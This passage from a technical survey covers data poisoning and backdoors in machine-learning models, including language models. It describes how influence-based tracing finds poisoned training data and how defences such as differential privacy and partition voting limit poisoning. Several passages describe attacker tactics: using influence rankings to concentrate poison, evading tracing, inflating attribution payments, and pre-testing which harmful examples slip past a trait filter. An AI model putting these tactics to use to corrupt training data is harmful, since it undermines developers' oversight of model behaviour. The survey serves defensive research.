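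The method works without advance knowledge of the attack type or a dataset known to be clean. It requires the full training data, copies of the model saved during training, and a list of predictions worth checking. The model's owner can arrange all of these, but an outside investigator usually can't.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the removal step on four published attacks. Two were backdoors, one triggered by a burst of noise that made a speech recogniser mishear digits and the other by a pattern of altered pixels in photographs. The other two each changed the prediction for one unaltered input, which was a photograph in one attack and a phrase given to a movie-review sentiment model in the other. The table shows the results with GAS.

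| Attack | Success before removal (%) | Poison removed (%) | Clean data removed (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 99.8 | 98.4 | 0.07 | 0.0 |
| Photograph backdoor | 90.5 | 87.6 | 0.50 | −0.1 |
| Text poisoning | 97.9 | 99.6 | 0.02 | +0.2 |
| Photograph poisoning | 77.9 | 65.1 | 0.02 | 0.0 |

The attack's success on the chosen target always fell to zero, but only because the method keeps removing data until it does. The low rate of false alarms is more impressive, since an earlier defence designed for the photograph poisoning attack removed 4.3% of the clean data on average.

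For these figures, the researchers told the method which input was the target. They separately tested whether it could find targets itself, and it did so almost perfectly for the speech backdoor, the photograph backdoor and the text poisoning. For the photograph poisoning, it usually ranked the one true target first. The text model had only 125 million parameters, so these results are little help in predicting how accurate the method would be, or how much computation it would need, on the largest language models.

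Better rankings could also help an attacker who can delete training records choose which ones to delete. In a test without any poison, Hammoudeh and Lowd chose a photograph, deleted the training examples that ranked highest for it and retrained the network. Whatever share of the data they deleted, using the renormalised rankings caused the retrained networks to misclassify the photograph at least as often as using the original rankings.

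### Starting from one wrong prediction

Sometimes an owner already has a wrong prediction to explain, such as a stop sign that a model read as a speed limit. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) start from one such prediction because they too found that standard estimates failed to identify the poison. Their method measures how the scores change when the owner alters the test image.

The owner pairs the image with a random label and blurs it, rotates it or shifts its colours, then recalculates the influence of every training example. A poisoned example supports a link between the attacker's pattern and the attacker's chosen label, and its support should collapse once the alterations break that link. Write $S(z,z_{\text{test}})$ for the support that training example $z$ gives to the prediction, and $a_j$ for the $j$th alteration. The change is

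$$\Delta_j(z)=S\big(z,a_j(z_{\text{test}})\big)-S(z,z_{\text{test}}).$$

The method flags $z$ if this change is strongly negative for nearly all the alterations. For a clean example, the change may be strongly negative for some alterations, but seldom for nearly all of them.

Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100 after poisoning between 0.25% and 1% of the 50,000 training images in each. One attack hides a faint pattern across the whole image and changes the label. Another, Witches' Brew, subtly changes the pixels but leaves the labels correct. BadNet puts a small patch in the corner and changes the label. In the table, "found" is the percentage of poisoned images that each method flagged, and "correct flags" is the percentage of flagged images that were poisoned.

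| Data and attack | Ordinary influence: found | Ordinary influence: correct flags | Δ-Influence: found | Δ-Influence: correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 100 | 2.9 | 100 | 13.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 17.4 | 0.8 | 19.4 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 67.1 | 2.8 | 99.1 | 17.6 |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 96.8 | 0.9 | 100 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 47.2 | 0.4 | 62.4 | 2.1 |
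| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 70.0 | 3.2 | 96.9 | 37.3 |

Ordinary influence functions caught all 500 images with the faint pattern on CIFAR-10, but flagged about 17,000 images in total, a third of the dataset. Δ-Influence flagged fewer than 4,000. In every test, though, most of the images it flagged were clean. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 1% to 8% of the clean images, many more than Hammoudeh and Lowd's method removed. But the attacks and networks were different, and Li and colleagues didn't include renormalised influence in their comparison, so these results don't show which method is better.

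Li and colleagues tuned their method's thresholds on a small validation set to balance detection against false alarms. Measuring that balance seems to require some known poisoned examples, although they describe the method as needing no prior knowledge of the attack. An owner without such examples might get worse results.

Tracing is more accurate when it starts from several wrong predictions. On a set of larger photographs with BadNet patches, the share of flags that were correct rose from 49% with one affected test image to 67% with five, and barely changed with ten. Starting from a known poisoned training image was less reliable than starting from a wrong prediction. When Li and colleagues traced Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 this way, they found only 8.4% of the poison, and the attack still worked every time after retraining.

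### Whether removal repairs the model

A defender who finds most of the poisoned data may still fail to stop the attack, and sometimes a defender can stop it without finding most of the data. After Li and colleagues deleted the flagged images and retrained from scratch, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Deleting the images that ordinary influence functions flagged brought the success rate below 5% in only three of the six.

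In the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, the method found fewer than a fifth of the poisoned images, but removing them stopped the attack completely. When the rest were removed instead, the attack still succeeded every time, so it evidently depended on the few images the method had found. With the faint-pattern attack, by contrast, an owner had to find nearly all the poisoned images before the model recovered. The detection rate is therefore a poor guide to whether removing the detected images will repair a model, and an owner has to retrain and test it to find out.

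Retraining is expensive, so owners would like to use machine unlearning instead. But Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing unlearning algorithms failed to remove Witches' Brew even when they had the complete list of poisoned images. Only retraining without any of those images worked.

Li and colleagues had mixed results with unlearning. One method that avoids full retraining, called catastrophic forgetting, removed the poison about as well as retraining and kept the model accurate. Two others, SCRUB and SSD, removed the poison but made the model noticeably less accurate, because they also erased what it had learned from the many clean images flagged by mistake. A fourth, BadT, failed to remove the poison. Their experiments don't explain why catastrophic forgetting worked when Pawelczyk and colleagues had found unlearning so unreliable, so retraining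 remains the safer choice for important models.

Fixing one prediction can also leave others compromised. For each backdoor, Hammoudeh and Lowd used a single known target to clean the training data, then tried the trigger on other inputs. The speech backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the photograph backdoor's fell from 90.5% to 11.9%. A school that stopped removing fake essays once the cyclist essay got its proper grade might leave enough of them in the data to affect another student's grade.

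Removing clean examples along with the poisoned ones also lowers accuracy. For Witches' Brew, the CIFAR-10 model was 91.0% accurate after the flagged images were removed, compared with 92.2% after the removal that took out only poisoned images. Overall accuracy could hide a larger drop for a small group, such as the few children in Koh and Liang's hospital data.

### Tracing a behaviour instead of one prediction

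With language models, the problem is often a general tendency that no single answer shows fully. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. An owner who sees this wants to know which training examples caused it.

Tracing a single harmful answer can lead to the wrong data, because influence functions also respond to incidental wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe an answer that recommended violent revenge and mentioned identity checks and free speech laws in passing. When they grouped the training data by topic, ordinary influence functions linked the answer to the groups on legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

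Their method asks what made a trait more active inside the model, instead of what made this exact answer more likely. It needs a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations that corresponds to the trait. Earlier researchers had found such directions for several traits, including one they labelled "evil". Let $f_v(x)$ be how strongly an input $x$ activates that direction. The score for a training example $z$ is

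$$\nabla f_v(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

which is the usual influence formula with the trait's activation in place of the test loss (and the opposite sign). For the answer about revenge, this score pointed to training data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

To check the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the highest-ranked examples, fine-tuned again from the start and had another language model judge how evil the answers were. On every dataset, removing these examples made the answers substantially less evil, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions.

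They also did the reverse and trained only on the highest-ranked examples. Training on the top 10% to 20% could produce a more evil model than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, the full dataset produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and the selected examples produced roughly ten times that. The experiment confirms that a small part of the data can drive most of the behaviour. An attacker with a limited number of examples could therefore concentrate the poison by using the same ranking to decide which ones to plant.

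A much faster method uses no gradients. It runs each training example through the model and measures how strongly the example activates the trait's direction. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. This method worked well when the harmful training data resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed entirely on the maths dataset, where the errors don't look evil.

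On a real collection of human-written conversations, the low-compute method gave the best result. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that the method ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. All these evil scores are low on a scale of 100, so the safety gain was modest, but the owner would also need far less data.

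These results are encouraging for an owner who already suspects a particular trait. Tracing can't begin until someone has found a direction for that trait, so the method can't trace a backdoor that nobody suspects. Poison also made up half of each synthetic dataset, whereas Souly and colleagues planted a working backdoor with 250 documents among millions. Kowal and colleagues didn't test whether their method could find poison that rare.

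### Raising a score for money

Some proposals would use attribution to pay people for their data, which gives contributors a reason to raise their scores even if they don't care what the model predicts. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers a scenario in which a developer pays for the 100 training examples with the most influence on each test prediction. Contributors supply new data at regular intervals, and most of the old data stays in the training set. A dishonest contributor can therefore learn from the current model before submitting data for the next one.

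The contributor can make only small changes to real data and cannot change the labels. In one attack, the contributor knows what kind of data the developer uses and how the developer trains, and practises on surrogate models. In the other, the contributor knows neither and can only query the current model. Attribution methods tend to give unusual examples high scores, and the second attack exploits this by altering each example until the current model is less sure of the right label. This makes the example an outlier for the next model without making it look strange to a person.

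The second attack increased payments to between 1.85 and 6.43 times what the unaltered data would have earned. In the largest case, a contributor who supplied about 1% of a set of handwritten digits would have received 0.98% of the payments with honest data and 6.31% with altered data. The attack also worked on a small language model trained on Shakespeare, where the contributor's share rose from 0.35% to 0.92%. The version with surrogate models increased payments by about two to five times, and still doubled them when the surrogate had a different design from the real network.

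Wang and colleagues' claim that random changes of the same size had almost no effect holds in only two of the three cases they report. In the third, a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, random changes raised the contributor's share from 0.95% to 1.25%. The query-based attack raised it to 1.76%, so more than a third of that gain might have come from noise of any kind.

Renormalisation might reduce such gains, since a high loss would no longer raise an example's score. Nobody has tested it against these attacks, and it probably wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the attacks also raised payments under Data Shapley. That method averages how much each example improves models trained on different subsets of the data, and it has no gradients to rescale.

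*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Each trains on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. Hospitals that train a model this way might divide their reimbursement using scores for how much each one's changes seem to improve it. In the attack, one participant adds a few synthetic examples to its own training data, mostly from classes that it lacks, and keeps its changes similar in size and direction to honest ones. It sees only the shared model and its own data, but can work out roughly how the server calculates the scores.

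Gao and colleagues report that this consistently raised the participant's score and lowered most others' scores, without reducing the model's accuracy or setting off checks for abnormal changes. It is less clear whether all of this is fraud, because they explain the attack partly by saying that the synthetic examples fill gaps and bring small, repeated improvements, which the server is meant to reward. It is unfair because a participant can earn the credit with generated images while other hospitals supply real patients' records.

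The attackers in both studies are contributors, but the model's owner could also cheat by misreporting the scores used to calculate payments. Contributors couldn't check those scores without access to the private model and everyone else's data.

### When the attacker knows about the tracing

An attacker who expects the owner to trace poison will try to make it look less influential. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on the photograph poisoning attack, which had been the hardest for their method to detect. They changed the attack to minimise the poisoned images' GAS scores, estimated on surrogate models, while still trying to flip the target's prediction.

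This hardly helped the attacker. A measure of how well the method ranked the poison fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the target's average rank went from 1.16 to 1.28. The owner could still correct the target's prediction while losing at most 0.18% of the clean data for any pair of classes. For one pair, though, this removed less than a fifth of the poisoned images.

Poison has to influence the target to work, so it should be somewhat hard to hide, but detection isn't guaranteed. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested only one attack that tries to hide, and limited memory forced them to weaken it, which cut its success rate from 78% to 64%. They also acknowledge that their method may miss an attack that needs very few examples, or one that makes up around 10% of the data and so no longer stands out.

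An attacker could also plant examples that make the defence delete too much clean data. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting how much data the defence can remove automatically and having a person investigate once it reaches that limit.

Tracing from a prediction the owner knows is wrong should hold up best. The owner can retrain without the flagged examples and see whether the prediction changes, so they will notice a misleading score, although it still wastes time and clean data. Scanning for unknown targets is more fragile, because an attacker who keeps the scores ordinary gives the owner nothing to investigate. Filtering by trait has the same weakness, and nobody has tested it against someone trying to evade it. The version that takes the least compute may be especially exposed, because it needs only the model as it was before fine-tuning. If that model is public, an attacker can check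 in advance which harmful examples would pass.

Payments are the hardest use of attribution to protect from manipulation, because a contributor who inflates a score causes no wrong prediction that would prompt an inquiry. The developer could retrain without that contributor's data to measure its actual value, but doing so for every contributor would require the repeated retraining that attribution was supposed to avoid.

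## Limiting disclosure, edits and the weight of single examples

Tracing starts after a model has trained on the bad data. An owner can also act earlier by hiding which examples matter, protecting the data from changes, or training the model so that a few examples can't determine a prediction.

The two papers with the most direct warnings about influence-guided edits suggest defences but don't test them. Yang, Xu and Yu recommend data checks, access controls and more robust models. Rosser and colleagues suggest looking for examples with abnormal influence, tracking where data came from, and making models less likely to concentrate influence in a few documents.

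Other researchers have tested some of these ideas. Hammoudeh and Lowd's influence-based detection still worked against poisoned examples designed to keep their influence scores low. The outlier filters that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tried on spam data did not stop their influence attack. Researchers have also tested differential privacy, one of the methods that change how the model learns, against edits chosen by gradient, but only on small models.

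### Who sees the influential examples

A school could show the memoir essay to a vetted reviewer instead of the student. The reviewer would check the essay and its label, then tell the student the outcome. The student couldn't check the evidence and would have to trust the reviewer. Attackers would also have a reason to steal reviewers' accounts. An insider, or an attacker with a good surrogate model, wouldn't need the explanation.

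Reporting the total influence of a group of examples discloses less than identifying each one. The school might say that essays from one exam board accounted for most of the downward influence on the grade. That could reveal a general problem with the board's essays, but it wouldn't help a student show that one label was wrong. An attacker could still learn from it which source to imitate when planting new essays.

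Limiting the number of explanations works well against bulk copying. Shokri and colleagues needed about 3.7 million queries to recover nearly all of their photographs, so even a generous limit would have stopped them. But someone who wants to flip one prediction may need only the explanation for that prediction, and a person honestly appealing it needs the same explanation.

A school could also add random noise to the scores. The standard method draws noise whose average size is the largest change any one record could cause, divided by a privacy level $\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise and more privacy. If the school limits every influence score to between −1 and 1, replacing the essay behind a score could change the score by up to 2. At $\varepsilon=1$, the noise would then average 2 in size, twice the largest score allowed, and a ranking based on such scores would be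 close to random.

Noise distorts totals much less than individual scores. If 1,000 essays from an exam board have an average score of 0.1, their total is 100, and noise of 2 changes it by only 2%. This ignores the small effect that replacing one essay has on the others' scores. So the school can protect individual essays and still report useful totals, but it can't both give the student an accurate score for the memoir essay and hide that essay's contribution.

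Adding less noise would keep the ranking useful, but perhaps to attackers as well. In the abstention experiments, a small language model's ranking shared fewer than half of its top examples with a larger model's, but still picked out good examples to rewrite. A student needs the ranking to find the right essay, but an attacker can tolerate a rougher one as long as enough of the chosen examples influence the prediction.

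If the school adds fresh noise to each answer, a student can ask the same question repeatedly and average the answers to reduce the noise. The school can prevent this by storing the first answer and repeating it, but the student could submit slightly different versions of the essay, so noise works best alongside a limit on queries.

### Checking that the data has not changed

A content hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the string, so an owner who stores a hash for every training example can recalculate the hashes before retraining and find any altered examples. The hash has to cover the label as well as the content, or the check will miss relabelling.

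Hashing each example separately doesn't reveal a deletion, because the remaining examples still match their hashes. To detect a deletion, the owner needs a hash of the complete list. An attacker who can edit the data might also be able to edit the hashes, so the maintainers should sign each version of the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the list is genuine.

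Signed versions of the dataset are also useful after an attack. Tracing can't find a deleted memoir essay, but comparing two versions would show that it is missing. The school could then restore it, retrain the model and see whether the cyclist essay's grade went back down.

A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone first hashed it. If the student's friends submit a fake essay labelled A, its hash will match at every later check. The same is true of a Wikipedia snapshot that includes a false edit. Hashing would protect an image list against someone who buys an expired domain after the maintainers calculate the hashes, but not against someone who already controlled the page.

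The owner would also have to hash the numbers that training reads. Koh and Liang's altered photographs rounded to the same 8-bit pixel values as the originals, so a hash of the rounded images would have missed every change.

Provenance records show who supplied an example, when, and who approved later changes. They don't show whether a contribution is good, but if one fake essay turns up, the school can use them to find everything else from the same account, though a careful attacker would use several accounts.

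### Slowing down edits and checking labels twice

Access control limits who can change the training data, and requiring a second person to approve each change stops a single dishonest or hacked insider from acting alone. Neither measure helps with data from public websites, where the owner doesn't control who writes.

Holding new data back before training gives moderators time to find vandalism, as with the Wikipedia snapshots, but the model learns about recent events later.

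For labels, the owner can have two people work independently and send disagreements to a third. With one worker per post, an attacker who controls a tenth of the workers can expect to reach about five of the 49 posts behind a typical hate-speech prediction. With two workers, assigned at random, both belong to the attacker only 1% of the time, so the attacker can expect to control both labels for about half a post. (A dishonest third worker could still settle a few of the disagreements.)

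Double labelling roughly doubles the cost. An owner could save money by rechecking only the examples with the most influence on important predictions, which are the ones an attacker would target. These examples differ from one prediction to another, so this works only if the owner knows which predictions matter. Rechecking labels also misses examples with altered content and a correct label, such as Koh and Liang's dog and fish images.

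### Making influence less concentrated

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to make models robust. Some methods favour reliable examples during training, and others examine or repair a finished model. Those that work on a finished model need access to its internals and a small set of data known to be clean. An owner who suspects poisoning may not have such data.

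An owner can start by measuring how fragile the model is. Yang, Xu and Yu propose using the size of the smallest set of training examples that would reverse a prediction if relabelled, because some high-confidence predictions depend on only a few labels. Reversing a prediction typically took more relabelling with BERT features than with word counts. Better features may therefore make an attack harder, although relabelling still flipped about as many predictions with BERT as with word counts.

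Simply reducing every example's influence isn't enough. In the four-point model, the weight was $3/15=0.2$, and relabelling the point at $x=3$ changed it to $-0.2$. A penalty of $\lambda w^2$ on the weight gives

$$w=\frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=15$, the weight is 0.1, and the same edit changes it to −0.1. The edit moves the weight half as far, but the original prediction was also half as far from zero, so the prediction still flips. Whether an edit flips a prediction depends on the example's influence relative to the prediction's margin. In models with more features, a penalty can help by making a prediction depend on more examples, but the model's owner would have to measure whether it does.

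### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the result of training. It requires randomness, usually noise added to the training objective or to the finished parameters. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let $M$ be the training method. Pure differential privacy at level $\varepsilon$ means that for every set of possible models $S$,

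$$P(M(D')\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(M(D)\in S).$$

The set $S$ could be all the graders that would give the cyclist essay an A. Changing one training essay can then multiply the chance of an A by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A second change can multiply it by $e^{\varepsilon}$ again, and so on, which after $k$ changes gives

$$P(\text{A after } k \text{ edits})\le e^{k\varepsilon}P(\text{A before}).$$

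With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and ten edits, the factor is $e^{1}$, or about 2.7. If the essay had a 1% chance of an A, the attacker can raise it to at most 2.7%, whichever edits they choose. With $\varepsilon=1$ and the same ten edits, the factor is about 22,000, so the bound is far above 100%.

The chance of a grade below A also can't fall by more than the same factor. If the chance of an A starts at 40%, ten edits at $\varepsilon=0.1$ leave at least a 22% chance of a lower grade, so the chance of an A is at most 78%. The guarantee is therefore much more useful for predictions that rarely change between training runs than for borderline ones. With ten edits at $\varepsilon=1$ and a 1% starting chance, this second bound allows the chance of an A to reach 99.995%, which is no protection in practice.

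In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) prove this result for any attack goal that can be written as an average cost. They also use it to derive the minimum number of edits an attacker needs. Making an outcome ten times as likely takes at least $\ln(10)/\varepsilon$ edits, which rounds up to 24 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and three at $\varepsilon=1$. These numbers don't depend on dataset size.

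The number of edits also depends on how the owner defines a difference of one example. Ma and colleagues count replacing an example as one change. If the definition covers only adding or removing examples, a replacement counts as two changes, and the factor for ten replacements at $\varepsilon=0.1$ rises from 2.7 to 7.4.

A weaker version of differential privacy allows a small extra probability, $\delta$, for each change. For ten edits at $\varepsilon=0.1$, setting $\delta=0.00001$ adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the bound. But Ma and colleagues point out that under this version an attacker might achieve their goal completely with a finite number of edits, which pure differential privacy rules out.

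### Testing private models against chosen edits

Ma and colleagues also attacked private versions of logistic regression and ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Their attacker knew the data and the training method but not the random noise. One way of choosing which records to edit was to calculate how quickly the attacker's objective would change as each record changed, then pick the records with the fastest change. This is close to Koh and Liang's pixel method. A slower method let the attacker alter every record, with a penalty for moving them, then chose the records that moved furthest. The slower method generally worked best when combined with edits that accounted for the noise.

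Ten edits to an artificial dataset of 317 points did not move the model much towards the attacker's goals. More edits did more damage, as the theory predicts. In a test on medical records from 310 orthopaedic patients, the attack's goal was to make a model with $\varepsilon=0.1$ classify ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal. Altering up to 100 records pushed the average loss past the point where the model would be undecided. Even at this strict level, the guarantee allows a factor of about 22,000 for 100 edits, so the attack's success doesn't contradict it.

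The attacks still did less harm than the bounds allowed. Ma and colleagues suggest either that the bounds are too pessimistic for these models because they ignore how the models learn, or that a better attack exists. It would be risky for a model's owner to assume the first explanation is right.

The noise reduces accuracy, especially when there is little data. For example, replacing one of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 moves their average by at most $1/n$, so noise with an average size of $1/(n\varepsilon)$ is enough. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 0.01 for 1,000 numbers but 0.1 for 100. A model with many parameters generally needs more noise, because one example can affect all of them.

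Small groups are likely to suffer most. In Koh and Liang's hospital data, the model had only four children to learn from. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, removing all four could change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5. The model therefore couldn't learn much from these children, even though it had accurate records for them.

Publishing exact attribution scores can also undo the privacy protection. The guarantee covers the output of the noisy training process, but computing an influence score uses the original training record again. An owner who trains privately and then shows people the most influential records has still disclosed those records.

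### Letting separate models vote

Partition voting limits an example's influence without adding noise. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a method in which the owner divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes the most common prediction. Adding or deleting an example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. The defence is therefore certified, meaning that a prediction provably stays the same for up to a stated number of data edits.

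Suppose 50 models vote on the cyclist essay, 35 for a grade below A and 15 for an A. Each corrupted part can take a vote from the majority and give it to the other side, which narrows the gap by two. After nine, the vote is 26 to 24 and the grade stands. After ten it is tied, and a fixed rule decides. The general formula for the number of parts that an attacker can corrupt without changing the result is

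$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the top two classes and $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

The part an example is assigned to has to depend only on the example itself. Otherwise, inserting one essay might move others into different parts and change many votes. Levine and Feizi used a hash to assign examples. If an attacker alters an existing essay, its hash may change and move it to another part, so a single alteration can affect two parts. The 35 to 15 result is therefore safe against nine additions or deletions but only four alterations.

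The guarantee holds however the attacker chose the edits, even if one bad example can completely control the model trained on its part of the data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) says the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the attacker has to edit the training data to plant them.

Each model sees only a fraction of the data, so accuracy can fall sharply. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The median guarantee is the number of changes at which half the test images are still both correctly classified and certified. A second version of the method protects only against label changes.

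| Data | Parts | Accuracy, any edit (%) | Median guarantee, additions or deletions | Accuracy, labels only (%) | Median guarantee, label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2 | 9 | 90.9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7 | 5 | 90.3 | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5 | None | 89.0 | 392 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9 | 448 | 95.6 | 485 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4 | 509 | 93.9 | 645 |

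The CIFAR-10 classifier in Engstrom and colleagues' experiment was 92% accurate before their attack, though it used a different network. The general version therefore lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by perhaps 20 percentage points to protect half the test images against up to nine additions or deletions. That would cover an attack that altered one or two photographs, as some of Koh and Liang's did, but not Infusion, which altered 100.

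Splitting the training data into more parts raises the highest possible guarantee, which is half the number of parts, but leaves each model with less data. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 reduced both accuracy and the median guarantee. Digits are easier to learn from a few examples, so the owner can split a digit dataset into many more parts.

The label-only version does better because it assumes the photographs haven't been altered, so all the models can share features learned from the full unlabelled set, and only the labels are divided. It also assigns an example to the same part whatever its label, so changing a label affects only one part. Its guarantee doesn't cover attackers who can alter the photographs.

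*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the guarantees by reusing each example in several voters. Better voting schemes may not add much more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient learner. A constant factor can still matter a great deal to an owner, but models that learn from fewer examples look like the more promising way to get stronger guarantees.

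### Counting the labels an attacker really needs

Levine and Feizi's guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that changing one label is always enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many label changes each model requires, then finds the fewest changes that would overturn the result. If every model in the 35 to 15 vote required three, changing ten votes would take 30 label changes instead of ten.

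They do this by treating a neural network as infinitely wide, which makes training mathematically equivalent to a simpler method based on the similarity between inputs. One version caps the weight of each training example so tightly that all the examples reach the cap. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the prediction for a test input $x_t$ is then just the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i K(x_i,x_t),$$

where $K$ measures similarity as the network represents it. As with relabelling in a least-squares model, switching the labels that most support the prediction, largest first, is the best possible attack, so the calculation covers the influence-guided attacker exactly. It is also an example of limiting concentrated influence, since no training example can have more weight than another, although similar examples still matter more.

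On CIFAR-10, with a related model and a strong penalty, dividing the data into ten parts gave a median guarantee against 219 label changes, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. A single model trained on all the data could certify some predictions against as many as 1,000 changes, or 2% of the labels. Under Levine and Feizi's assumption, voting among 1,000 models can never certify a prediction against more than 500. If the individual models are already robust, dividing the data may do more harm than good.

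Levine and Feizi's median of 392 with 1,000 parts is still higher than 219. The two studies used different models and defined the median slightly differently, so the newer result is better evidence for using fewer parts with a given model than for a stronger defence overall. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also note that their certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For real networks, the certificates become more accurate as the layers get wider.

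### Guarantees for language models

Voting is harder with language models because each token affects the next. If an attacker changes the first word of an answer, a guarantee about the second word no longer applies. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore have the models vote on every token and take the weakest guarantee across those tokens.

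A model owner may want to guarantee that an answwon't change at all, or only that it won't become a particular harmful answer. The weaker guarantee is often enough, since opening with a different harmless word does no damage, and attackers usually need more edits to force one specific answer than to change the answer at all.

The largest ensemble tested had 500 copies of OLMo-2-1B, each fine-tuned on 100 examples of choosing the right software tool. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples to make the ensemble choose a particular wrong tool. The ensemble chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning, but this comparison doesn't show how much dividing the training data reduced accuracy.

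Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel on enough processors would remove the delay but cost more money. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163.

The largest model tested was Qwen1.5-4B, which has four billion parameters and was trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. With 20 parts and one changed example, plain voting guaranteed that an average of 6.3 tokens of an answer would stay the same. With nine changed examples, the average fell to less than half a token. A run-off between the leading candidates raised it to 1.3 tokens, or about the first word.

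Voting worked better in practice than these guarantees imply. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the ensembles reduced the attack's success rate in every case they tried, from 49% to 6% in the case where it had been highest. The attack wasn't designed to defeat the vote, however, and one that was might do more damage.

These guarantees cover only fine-tuning or preference data. The copies start from the same pretrained model, so a poisoned document in its pretraining data could affect every vote. Protecting pretraining the same way would require training many models from scratch on separate parts of the data, so each would have far less to learn from. A developer could still use voting for a narrow, important task with its own fine-tuning data, such as deciding which payments an AI agent may make.

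### Matching defences to attack steps

| Defence | Attack step it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Showing examples only to vetted reviewers | Learning from an explanation which records to edit | Insiders, stolen reviewer accounts and surrogate models |
| Reporting totals or noisy scores | Identifying a particular record | Choosing a source to imitate; rough rankings if the noise is light |
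| Limiting queries | Reconstructing the training data | The one explanation that a targeted attack needs |
| Hashes and signed versions | Altering, relabelling or deleting stored examples | Data that was bad when first collected |
| Access control and second approval | Unauthorised changes, or changes by one insider | Public sources and insiders who work together |
| Review delays | Getting short-lived or obvious edits into training | Changes that reviewers can't recognise |
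| Second labelling | Mislabelling by individual workers | Altered content with correct labels |
| Influence-based tracing | Keeping planted examples in the data after a suspicious prediction | Deleted examples and attacks that nobody suspects |
| Differential privacy | Flipping a stable prediction with a few edits | Many edits, weak privacy levels and borderline predictions |
| Partition voting | Flipping a prediction with fewer edits than the certified number | Larger attacks and poison in anything the voters share |
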